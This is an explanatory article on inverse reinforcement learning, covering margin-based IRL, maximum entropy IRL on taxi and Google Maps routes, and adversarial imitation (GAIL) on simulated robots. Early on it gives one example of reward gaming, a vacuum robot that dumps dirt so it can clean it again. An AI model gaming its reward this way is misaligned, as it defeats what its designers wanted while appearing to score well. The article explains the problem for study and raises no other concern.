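# Learning Reward Functions from Expert Demonstrations, and Where It Fails

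## What it means to infer an objective from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of how they act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score for good and bad outcomes, and a machine finds the highest-scoring behaviour by trial and error. In IRL, the machine starts with the behaviour and has to find the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Economists had by then spent a decade on a closely related problem, estimating people's preferences from their choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics.

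One practical reason to infer an objective from demonstrations is that reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often, and a programmer would have to give each an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify these weights, even though they can drive competently. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. A reward function that looks right can still produce bad behaviour. For example, if a vacuum robot earns a point for every bit of dirt it cleans up, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

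AI safety researchers became interested in IRL for the same reason. They use "value learning" to mean any method by which a machine learns what people want instead of being told, and IRL is one of the oldest proposed methods.

### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all work on IRL models behavior as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state, called the transition probability, depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby traffic, the actions would be steering and braking, and the transition probabilities would account for what other drivers might do next.

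A reward function gives each state, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with given probabilities. A demonstration, or expert trajectory, is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions. The expert is usually a person, though in many experiments it is another program.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a policy is the average discounted total it earns. Q(s,a) is the average discounted total from taking action a in state s, even if a deviates from the policy, and following the policy afterwards.

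One more quantity does a lot of work in this subject. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with later steps discounted, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

d(s,a) = the average of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t at which the state is s and the action is a.

The value of a policy is the sum of each state-action pair's occupancy times its reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function. An imitator that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure therefore does exactly as well as the expert, whatever the expert's objective, without having to infer it. But occupancy depends on the environment's transitions as well as the policy, so the match holds only in the environment where the learner achieved it.

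### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from an expert, does not use rewards. It trains a model on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a type of model, choosing a measure of the gap between predicted and actual actions, and minimising that gap. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it appeals mainly because it is simple.

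Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the clone's predictions affect the inputs it receives next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the expert's line, where there are fewer demonstrations and the next prediction is worse, so the car drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters when it runs.

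Errors compound when a clone can't recover from them. Suppose a clone takes a wrong action on one step in a hundred. If it recovers immediately each time, it behaves badly on an average of one step in a hundred, however long the task. If its first mistake instead leads to states no expert ever visited, and it never recovers, it spends an average of about half a step behaving badly in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. The task is ten times as long, but the number of bad steps is about seventy times as high. Real policies fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how easy it is to recover from mistakes in the task.

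The best-known remedy is DAgger. The clone acts, the expert labels each state the clone reached with the right action, the labels join the training data, and the process repeats. According to Gammelli and colleagues, DAgger works well across a wide range of tasks. But it needs an expert who stays available and can label situations they would never have got into.

### Why look for a reward instead

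The case for inferring a reward has three parts, and they are not equally strong.

A reward can be much shorter to state than a policy. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, a full policy had to specify an action for each of 16,384 cells, while the reward needed only 64 numbers, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. They also proved that the number of demonstrations sufficient to match the expert grows with the number of reward features and does not depend on the number of states. The guarantee is very loose. With the discount factor from their grid experiments, 0.99, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95% confidence. The shorter description also depends on someone supplying the right features, as Abbeel and Ng did for the grid.

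A reward may also carry over to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's example routes. If it clones the expert's actions, it learns to turn right at a particular junction but not what to do at junctions the expert never passed. If it instead learns that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general argument that a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a policy useless, while the goal behind the policy stays the same. Abbeel and Ng went further and called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also said that the whole field presupposes this, which is fair. The claim is plausible for the expert's true reward, but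 it may not hold for a reward that an algorithm has inferred.

Finally, a learner with the right reward might beat the expert. Copying a clumsy driver reproduces the clumsiness, but a learner that knows what the driver wanted can plan a better way to achieve it. Abbeel and Ng allow for this by assuming only that the expert tries to maximise some reward, without necessarily succeeding. This is the most attractive of the three promises, but it also depends most on getting the reward right, because the learner must deliberately follow the inferred reward where it conflicts with what the expert did.

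### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

Russell's 1998 statement of the problem is broad. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if necessary, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, made this precise for Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms. They assumed that the expert acts optimally, and began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. The condition is a local one. In every state, the expert's action must score at least as well as trying any other action once and then going back to the expert's policy:

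Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a), for every state s and every other action a.

Anyone who knows the transitions can write out these inequalities and look for rewards that satisfy them, but there are always far too many. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, because every action is then equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses this example to introduce the difficulty. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and treated it as the central issue in all of their algorithms.

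Their answer was a tie-breaking rule. Among the rewards that fit, choose the one that makes the expert's action win by the widest margin over the next-best action, added up over all states. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, sets out the two extra ingredients the rule needs. One is a cap on the size of the reward, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin. The other is a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which pushes the solution towards simple functions that are zero in most states. In symbols, the learner maximises

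Σₛ [ Q(s, expert's action) − the best Q(s, a) among the other actions ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and no |R(s)| may exceed the cap. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Ng and Russell gave one version for a small table of states, one for large or infinite state spaces with rewards built from features, and one for the realistic case in which the learner sees only sample trajectories. They described the rule itself as a heuristic, and a small example bears them out.

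### Three rewards for one corridor

Two buttons, left and right, move an agent along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Pressing towards a wall leaves the agent where it is. An expert always presses right. The problem is to infer from this what the expert wants.

Always pressing right is optimal under three candidate rewards: +1 in cell 3, +1 for pressing right in any cell, and zero everywhere. The table uses γ = 0.9. For each reward, it shows how much more pressing right is worth than pressing left in each cell, and the best behaviour if the corridor is extended to five cells.

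| Reward | Lead of right over left in cells 1, 2 and 3 | Total lead | Best behaviour in five cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in cell 3 | 0.81, 1.71, 0.90 | 3.42 | Go to cell 3, then step out and back for ever |
| +1 for pressing right | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | Go to cell 5 and keep pressing right |
| Zero everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Anything at all |

Watching this expert in the short corridor cannot separate the candidate rewards, but they lead to different behaviour in the long one. The agent with the cell reward hovers around cell 3, because it has only two buttons and cannot stand still without a wall beside it. The agent with the button reward continues past cell 3 to the far end. A behavioural clone would not know what to do there either, because it has no data for cells 4 and 5. Watching the expert in the longer corridor would show which reward is right, which is presumably why Russell specifies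 behaviour "in a variety of circumstances".

The margin rule does pick a winner, but its choice depends on γ, the learner's assumption about how much the expert cares about the future. With the same demonstrations, the cell reward wins by 3.42 to 3 at γ = 0.9, and the button reward wins by 3 to 2.88 at γ = 0.8.

The penalty matters just as much. Ng and Russell's version for small tables considers only rewards attached to states, which rules out the button reward. With γ back at 0.9, a cap of 1 and no penalty, the rule returns −1 in cells 1 and 2 and +1 in cell 3. With λ = 2 it returns +1 in cell 3 and zero elsewhere, which looks like a success. With λ = 4 it returns zero everywhere, which is the answer it was meant to exclude. The margin rule favors decisive and simple rewards. That preference may be reasonable, but it comes from the designer, and the demonstrations don't support it.

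### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts do not always press right. If the learner insists that every action was optimal, then one slip rules out the true reward. Most later work therefore replaces the perfect expert with a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose chance of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value:

probability of a in state s = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)), with the sum running over all the available actions a′.

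The parameter β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert chooses actions at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always taking the best action. At any β above zero, the expert makes bad mistakes less often than mild ones.

This makes the expert's mistakes evidence about the objective too, so a slightly unreliable expert can reveal more about it than a perfect one. In the three-cell corridor, with β = 1 and the values from the table, an expert with the cell reward presses right 69% of the time in cell 1, 85% in cell 2 and 71% in cell 3. An expert with the button reward presses right 73% of the time in every cell, and an expert who wants nothing presses right half the time. Given enough presses, an observer could tell the three experts apart in this corridor.

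This gain depends on how well the formula describes the expert, however, and real people may err in ways that no choice of β describes. Even if the formula is accurate, some ambiguity remains, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers also disagree about which values belong in the formula. Rawat and Rust point out that an early Bayesian method used the values of an agent who will act perfectly from the next step on, while later methods use "soft" values that also allow for the expert's future randomness.

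Machine learning researchers commonly interpret the randomness in the expert's choices as error. The economists in Rawat and Rust's account instead assume that the person always chooses the best action, but for reasons the observer cannot see. Under a standard assumption about how those unseen reasons vary, both interpretations give exactly the same probabilities, with the soft values in the formula. The choice of interpretation matters when the goal is to outperform the expert. A machine that removes a driver's detours improves on the driver if the detours were mistakes, but not if the driver was stopping to buy bread. The formula fits both cases equally well, and the recorded routes cannot be used to tell them apart.

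### Two standards of success

Whether an IRL method has worked depends on what anyone wanted from it, and there are two standards that are easy to confuse.

A learned policy meets the performance standard if it does well, judged by the expert's reward function, in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng, for example, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted amounts of each feature that the policy collects. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The true weights are one such set, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

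In each round, the algorithm chooses the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. At least one policy in the collection is then nearly as good as the expert, and a suitable random mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights from the last round need not be the expert's.

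A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε is guaranteed to do neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

The recovery standard is much more demanding than the performance standard, because it requires the reward itself to be right, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every number. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that trains on the button reward behaves perfectly even if the expert really wanted cell 3, so it passes the performance standard and fails on recovery, and nobody watching it there would notice. In a simulation, researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one, which they wrote themselves. When the expert is a person, there is no known true reward to compare with, and the usual substitute is to change the environment, train a fresh agent on the learned reward and see whether its behaviour still makes sense.

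How much it matters to recover the demonstrator's actual reward depends on how ambitious the project is. Narrow value learning aims to learn the objective of a particular task, such as parking a car or folding a shirt the way its owner likes it. If a robot will only ever fold shirts on the same table, good performance there may be enough. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what a person, or people in general, value, in enough detail that a machine could act on it in situations nobody has demonstrated. Good performance in the original environment is then little assurance, because the learned reward is meant to be used elsewhere. Most experimental work on IRL is narrow, and a good result on a narrow task is weak evidence about the ambitious project.

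Jiang and Singh helped to formalise a problem between the two, called repeated inverse reinforcement learning. An agent acts on behalf of one person through a sequence of tasks. Whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, it receives a demonstration of the right behaviour. Its aim is to cause as few surprises as possible. Like the longer corridor, each new task can reveal that a reward fitted the earlier demonstrations for the wrong reason.

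## Taxi routes: maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Abbeel and Ng needed only a few lines to prove that a policy matching the expert's feature expectations earns the same reward, whatever the weights. Write f(s) for the list of features of state s, w for the list of weights, and w·f(s) for the sum of each weight times its feature. Then

value of a policy = average of Σ γᵗ w·f(sₜ) = w · (average of Σ γᵗ f(sₜ)).

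The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the average, leaving the feature expectations (the expected feature totals) in brackets. If the expert also cares about something missing from the list of features, the learner may do worse than the expert, but Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the size of the missing part of the reward.

They tried this in a highway driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which included avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five recognisably. For the style in which the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the algorithm learned a small positive reward for collisions. This was slightly wrong, because the driver had been indifferent to collisions, but the resulting behaviour was about right.

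Very different driving can produce the same totals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then driving in circles on that trip until it reached them.

Suppose, for example, that three roads of 1, 2 and 3 miles join two towns, mileage is the only feature, and drivers average 2 miles a trip. A model matches that average if it always takes the middle road, splits its trips evenly between the shortest and the longest, or takes each road a third of the time. All three models earn the same average reward whatever the reward per mile, so reward can't be used to choose between them.

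### The least committed choice

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's feature totals. Entropy, −Σ P(path) log P(path), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With the three roads, each road gets a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues argue that any other choice would favour some paths over others without a basis in the features.

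Maximising entropy subject to these constraints is a standard calculus problem, and its solution has a simple form:

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·f(path′)), summed over all possible paths.

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path, with no discounting because every trip ends at its destination. The weights are the multipliers that enforce the matching constraints, and they also serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The expert is again Boltzmann-rational, but now chooses among whole paths.

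Suppose two routes have rewards of −1 and −2. Then exp(−1) is 0.368, exp(−2) is 0.135, and their sum, Z, is 0.503. The first route has probability 0.368/0.503, or about 0.73, and the second about 0.27. Rewards of −10 and −11 would give the same probabilities, because the model assumes that only the difference matters to drivers. That may not be true, since one extra minute probably matters less on a long trip than on a short one.

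To fit the weights, the learner maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The log-probability of a path is w·f(path) − log Z, and its slope with respect to the weights, averaged over the demonstrations, is

gradient = the expert's average feature totals − the model's average feature totals.

Suppose the two routes are 1 and 2 miles long, the current cost is 1 per mile, and drivers take the shorter route on nine trips out of ten. The drivers average 1.1 miles and the model averages 1.27. The gradient for mileage is the difference, −0.17, so the learner raises the cost per mile. It stops at about 2.2, where the model also takes the shorter route nine times in ten. That figure combines how much drivers dislike a mile with how consistently they act on that dislike. When the road network is known, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so the learner cannot get stuck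 on a poor answer.

Z and the model's averages, which depend on it, are hard to compute because the number of paths across a city grows exponentially with their length, making it impossible to list them all. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the list with a backward pass from the destination. For each road segment, they compute the total weight, exp(reward), of all paths from there to the destination, using the totals for the segments it leads to. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the origin then uses the turn probabilities to calculate each segment's expected number of visits under the model. This takes far less computation than listing paths, but the learner has to repeat both passes for each destination whenever the reward weights change.

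The path formula is exact only when each action has only one possible result, which is roughly true of turning left at a junction. Rawat and Rust note that when results are random, the 2008 method counts the environment's randomness as part of the entropy and so tends to favour risky behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

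The first large test used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of driving and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, noisy or circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest (about 1,850 trips) and tested on the other 7,403. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They used one set of weights for all 25 drivers.

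Each method predicted the route of a trip from its start and end. One baseline chose the fastest route. Maximum margin planning looks for costs that make the driver's route less costly than every alternative by a margin. The action-based model applies the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction, using the cost of the best route onwards from each turn.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
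|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 78.8% is a share of distance. Rawat and Rust describe it as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, but the figure is 53% by the stricter measure. Maximum entropy beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin. On the stricter measure, it led the fastest-route baseline by ten points, but the action-based model achieved about three quarters of that gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what drivers care about, rather than from the maximum entropy principle.

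The two probabilistic models differ most where routes share a stretch of road. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them start along the same street before splitting. The action-based model gives the separate route half the probability and the other two a quarter each. On the return trip, these probabilities can change because the junctions come in a different order. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third in both directions, which Ziebart and colleagues consider a decisive advantage.

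I'm not convinced it always is one, and transport researchers have long had a related worry.

If the two overlapping routes differ only by a side street, most people would call them one route, and counting them twice inflates their share. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections for such overlap that route-choice modellers developed for formulas of this kind.

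*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers with richer features, including time of day, traffic reports and a separate adjustable cost for every road segment. Using four fifths of the trips for training, Ziebart and colleagues matched 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips at the 90% level. A model that copied the turns drivers had made at each junction on the way to similar destinations scored 62.5% and 30.1%, well below the fastest-route rule. Most combinations of junction and destination appear rarely or never in the records, so this model often had no turns to copy. A modern behavioural clone that used road features would probably do better, but the result supports the claim that a reward can carry over to trips nobody has demonstrated.

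### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) scaled the method to a worldwide road network with 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They trained on 110 million trips. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual road segments. A small neural network computed the rest of the reward from features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

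They made the calculation manageable in three ways. They divided the world into regions and trained a reward model for each. They simplified the road graph, for instance by merging a segment with only one exit into the next one, which made training 2.7 times as fast. And they introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, an algorithm that considers many possible paths for the first H steps and then assumes the driver follows the single best route to the destination. If H is unlimited, this is maximum entropy IRL. With H = 10, it trained 70% faster and predicted routes slightly better, perhaps because people plan the next few turns more carefully than the distant ones.

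The main measure counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route exactly. The table gives results for driving in nine test cities.

| Method | Trips matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted features | 45.2% |
| Maximum entropy, adjustment for every segment | 49.2% |
| Maximum entropy, neural network and adjustments | 50.1% |
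| Receding horizon, neural network and adjustments | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the final model raised exact matches for driving from 42.8% to 49.6%. This gain of just under seven percentage points is the 16% relative improvement that Google advertises. About half of all trips still differ somewhere from the predicted route. The 24% improvement for mopeds and scooters comes from the test cities, since Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for those vehicles. As in Pittsburgh, the choice of algorithm mattered less than the description of the roads. The new algorithm's lead over maximum entropy in the table is 0.23 percentage points (p = 0.051).

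Maximum entropy training also produced spikes in the loss, the measure of error being minimised. Barnes and colleagues traced these to Z, which can become infinite. If every segment leads to two others, each extra segment doubles the number of paths and multiplies each path's weight by exp(−cost). When a segment costs less than about 0.69, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, and endlessly wandering paths take up all the probability. Careful starting values and learning rates controlled the problem, and the receding-horizon algorithm avoids it for any finite H.

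The adjustments for individual segments often corrected the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the system sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, since the gate was almost never closed, and training raised the segment's reward until the detour disappeared. This improved routes through Nottingham, but the model treated a map error as a driver preference, and the correction does not apply to any other road. Even without these adjustments, reward models trained in one region did worse in others.

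The learned reward carries over between destinations, which made it practical to use. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google calculates the reward of every segment in advance, stores the results and runs an ordinary route search for each request. He also reports improvements for users in live experiments but gives no figures. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the project as the largest published application of IRL.

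### Why roads suit the method

Few problems suit inverse reinforcement learning as well as taxi routing. The map gives the driver's possible actions and their results almost exactly, and the end of each trip shows the driver's goal. Fast algorithms for finding the best route have existed for decades. Road databases already record most of the features that drivers plausibly care about, so Ziebart and colleagues could fit 22 weights from fewer than 2,000 trips. Google needed far more demonstrations because it was fitting hundreds of millions of separate adjustments.

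Both studies also tested their models on the road network and driver population that supplied the training data. They met the previous section's performance standard but did not test recovery. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict what drivers would do after a new toll or a road closure, and they found little evidence from actual interventions.

Google's data came from people using the app's navigation, so many trips followed a route that Google had suggested. A driver who takes the suggested route may prefer it or may not know another one, and the GPS trace looks the same in both cases.

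## Simulated walking robots: imitation by fooling a discriminator

Maximum entropy IRL worked on roads because the learner had a map and could quickly recompute the likely routes whenever the reward weights changed. With a walking robot, the learner has no such map and can find out what a push at the knee does only by trying it, usually in a simulator. Learning good behaviour for a single reward function can take millions of simulated steps, and IRL has to repeat that search each time it slightly adjusts the reward.

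In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon questioned whether the learner needs the reward. Researchers often ran IRL only to get a policy that behaves like the expert, and judged the result by how well that policy performed. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy IRL ultimately leads to, then developed a way to train it directly. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), became the model for adversarial imitation. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, while the policy learns to fool it.

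### What IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces

Ho and Ermon's version of maximum entropy IRL looks for the reward function R that maximises

the expert's value − the highest (value + entropy) that any policy can reach − ψ(R),

where every value is a value under R. (They wrote this in costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The first two terms measure the expert's lead over the best alternative, with a bonus for random behaviour. The last term, ψ(R), is a regulariser: a penalty that discourages some reward functions, so that the learner does not fit accidents in a small set of demonstrations.

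IRL adjusts the reward to widen the expert's lead, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to close it. Ho and Ermon proved that the result is the same whichever adjustment comes first, so the learner can search for the policy instead of the reward. The final policy is the one that minimises

max over R of [ the expert's value − the policy's value − ψ(R) ] − the policy's entropy.

The expression in brackets depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, and ψ determines how the learner measures the distance between that occupancy measure and the expert's.

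Without a penalty, if the policy takes some action in some state even slightly less often than the expert does, a reward function can put an arbitrarily large reward on that state-action pair, so the bracket has no upper limit. It stays finite only if the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures agree everywhere. Unrestricted IRL followed by reinforcement learning is therefore an indirect way of copying the expert's occupancy measure. Each pair's reward enforces a match on that pair, just as the taxi model's 22 weights enforced a match on 22 features.

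An exact match is no use in practice because a few demonstrations cover a tiny part of a robot's possible states, and the learner would have to avoid every state the expert did not happen to visit. If ψ is a very strict penalty that allows only weighted sums of a few chosen features, with a limit on the size of the weights, the distance becomes the gap between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. That is manageable in large problems, but a policy can match every feature and still walk badly if the features leave out something important.

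### A penalty that turns the reward into a classifier

Ho and Ermon's penalty allows any reward function that is positive everywhere, and it depends only on the rewards of the expert's own state-action pairs. Each of those pairs adds a charge of

g(R) = R − ln(1 − e^(−R)).

The charge is lowest at R = 0.69 and grows without limit as R approaches zero or becomes very large. The formula looks arbitrary until it goes into the bracket above. Write D for 1 − e^(−R), which lies between 0 and 1, so that R = −ln(1 − D). On the expert's pairs, the reward minus the charge is ln D. On the learner's pairs, minus the reward is ln(1 − D). The quantity that IRL maximises has become

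the average of ln D over the expert's pairs + the average of ln(1 − D) over the learner's pairs.

This is the standard training score for a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. Searching for the reward and training the classifier are now the same job. (Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so the formulas in their paper look reversed.)

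For any fixed policy, the best possible classifier is

D(s,a) = the expert's d(s,a) / (the expert's d(s,a) + the learner's d(s,a)).

If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 and the reward is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If they visit it equally often, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If only the learner visits it, D and the reward are both 0. With this classifier, the distance between the two occupancy measures is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, so GAIL can imitate an expert exactly without anyone choosing features. With few demonstrations, it also relies on the discriminator being a smooth neural network, which gives similar scores to similar states, including states the expert never visited.

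### The alternating algorithm

GAIL is closely related to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator. An image generator can use the classifier's gradient to correct its images directly, but GAIL's policy receives the classifier's output only as a reward.

Training repeats four steps:

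1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising D on the expert's pairs and lowering it on the policy's.
3. Give each recorded pair a reward of −ln(1 − D).
4. Take one step on the policy towards a higher total reward.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update, because the estimated direction of improvement is noisy. GAIL updates each network before the other has finished learning, so it doesn't have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every reward. However, this means that each network's training target keeps changing, a problem later methods try to avoid.

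### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three classic control problems, a reaching task for a simple arm, and five simulated bodies that have to move forwards. The bodies range from the one-legged Hopper, with 11 numbers describing its state, to the Humanoid, with 376. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. They kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration.

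Each pair of numbers in the table gives the scores for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations. Higher scores are better, including on the tasks with negative scores.

| Task | Expert | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 200 | 1 / 10 | 72 / 177 | 200 / 200 |
| Acrobot | −75 | 1 / 10 | −131 / −95 | −77 / −79 |
| Mountain Car | −99 | 1 / 10 | −137 / −123 | −102 / −101 |
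| Reacher | −4 | 4 / 18 | −11 / −5 | −67 / −8 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4 / 25 | −494 / 3,719 | 4,516 / 4,840 |
| Hopper | 3,571 | 4 / 25 | 51 / 3,384 | 3,614 / 3,561 |
| Walker | 6,717 | 4 / 25 | 32 / 1,599 | 4,878 / 6,832 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4 / 25 | 1,612 / 3,236 | 3,187 / 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 80 / 240 | 1,397 / 5,661 | 10,201 / 10,362 |

GAIL did best on every task except Reacher, where a small entropy bonus improved its results but still left it behind. With four demonstrations, behavioral cloning scored 51 on Hopper, not much better than a random policy's 14, while GAIL matched the expert. Ho and Ermon also tested a method that matches feature expectations. It equalled the expert on Hopper but scored −2,053 on Ant with four demonstrations, far below a random policy's −70, so how well hand-chosen features work evidently depends on the robot.

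Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated the set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, keeping one step in twenty from each demonstration. They say this thinning is meant to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. The table therefore shows that GAIL does much more than cloning with scarce expert data, but it gives little evidence about how the two compare when data is plentiful.

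GAIL also needed a lot of practice, while cloning needs none. It used 25 million simulated steps on most of the walking tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon describe this as comparable to what their experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Using GAIL therefore avoids the work of writing a reward function but doesn't much reduce the practice the robot needs.

Some individual scores are also unreliable. For the larger tasks, each score averages 50 episodes from what was apparently a single trained policy. On Walker, cloning's score fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18, and the extra data is very unlikely to have caused that drop. The gaps on Hopper and HalfCheetah with four demonstrations are much too large to be explained by noise from training only one policy.

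### Perfect imitation makes the reward flat

The trained discriminator does not represent the expert's objective, although it began as the reward function in an IRL problem. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, their occupancy measures are equal, and the formula for the best classifier gives D = ½ everywhere. Every action in every state then gets a reward of 0.69, so a Hopper gets as much for lying on the floor as for hopping. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

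D settles at ½ only on pairs that the expert and the policy visit. The training data does not determine D anywhere else, so its output there depends on arbitrary details of training. Those outputs are no help in reusing the reward, because a new robot starting from scratch would spend most of its early training in those states.

A flat reward explains the expert's behavior only trivially, like the zero reward that Ng and Russell's margin rule was meant to exclude. GAIL has no such rule, and Ho and Ermon set even the entropy bonus to zero on every task but Reacher. This was fine for their purposes, since they wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert and were not trying to recover the expert's reward.

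Before that point, the discriminator carries information about how the policy currently differs from the expert. If a robot's strides are too short, longer strides earn more reward until it overcorrects, and then shorter strides do. Because the reward corrects one policy at one moment of training, a snapshot of it may be misleading for any other policy.

### A discriminator can be too accurate

The opposite problem appears at the start of training. An untrained robot collapses almost at once, and its states look nothing like the expert's. A good classifier can separate them perfectly, so D is close to 0 for everything the policy does. A slightly better attempt then earns almost the same reward as a worse one. Raising D from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.001 to the reward for a step, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.154.

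*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by limiting how much information about each state reaches the discriminator. A deliberately weak discriminator would not solve the problem, because it would also miss the differences that remain later on. In the paper's method, an encoder network compresses the state into a noisy code, and the discriminator receives only that code. Training keeps adjusting a penalty on information to hold the code's information about the state within a set limit. Peng and colleagues set this limit at 0.5, below the one bit needed to sort two equally common classes without error. The discriminator therefore cannot separate the groups perfectly, however different they are, and D changes gradually from one to the other.

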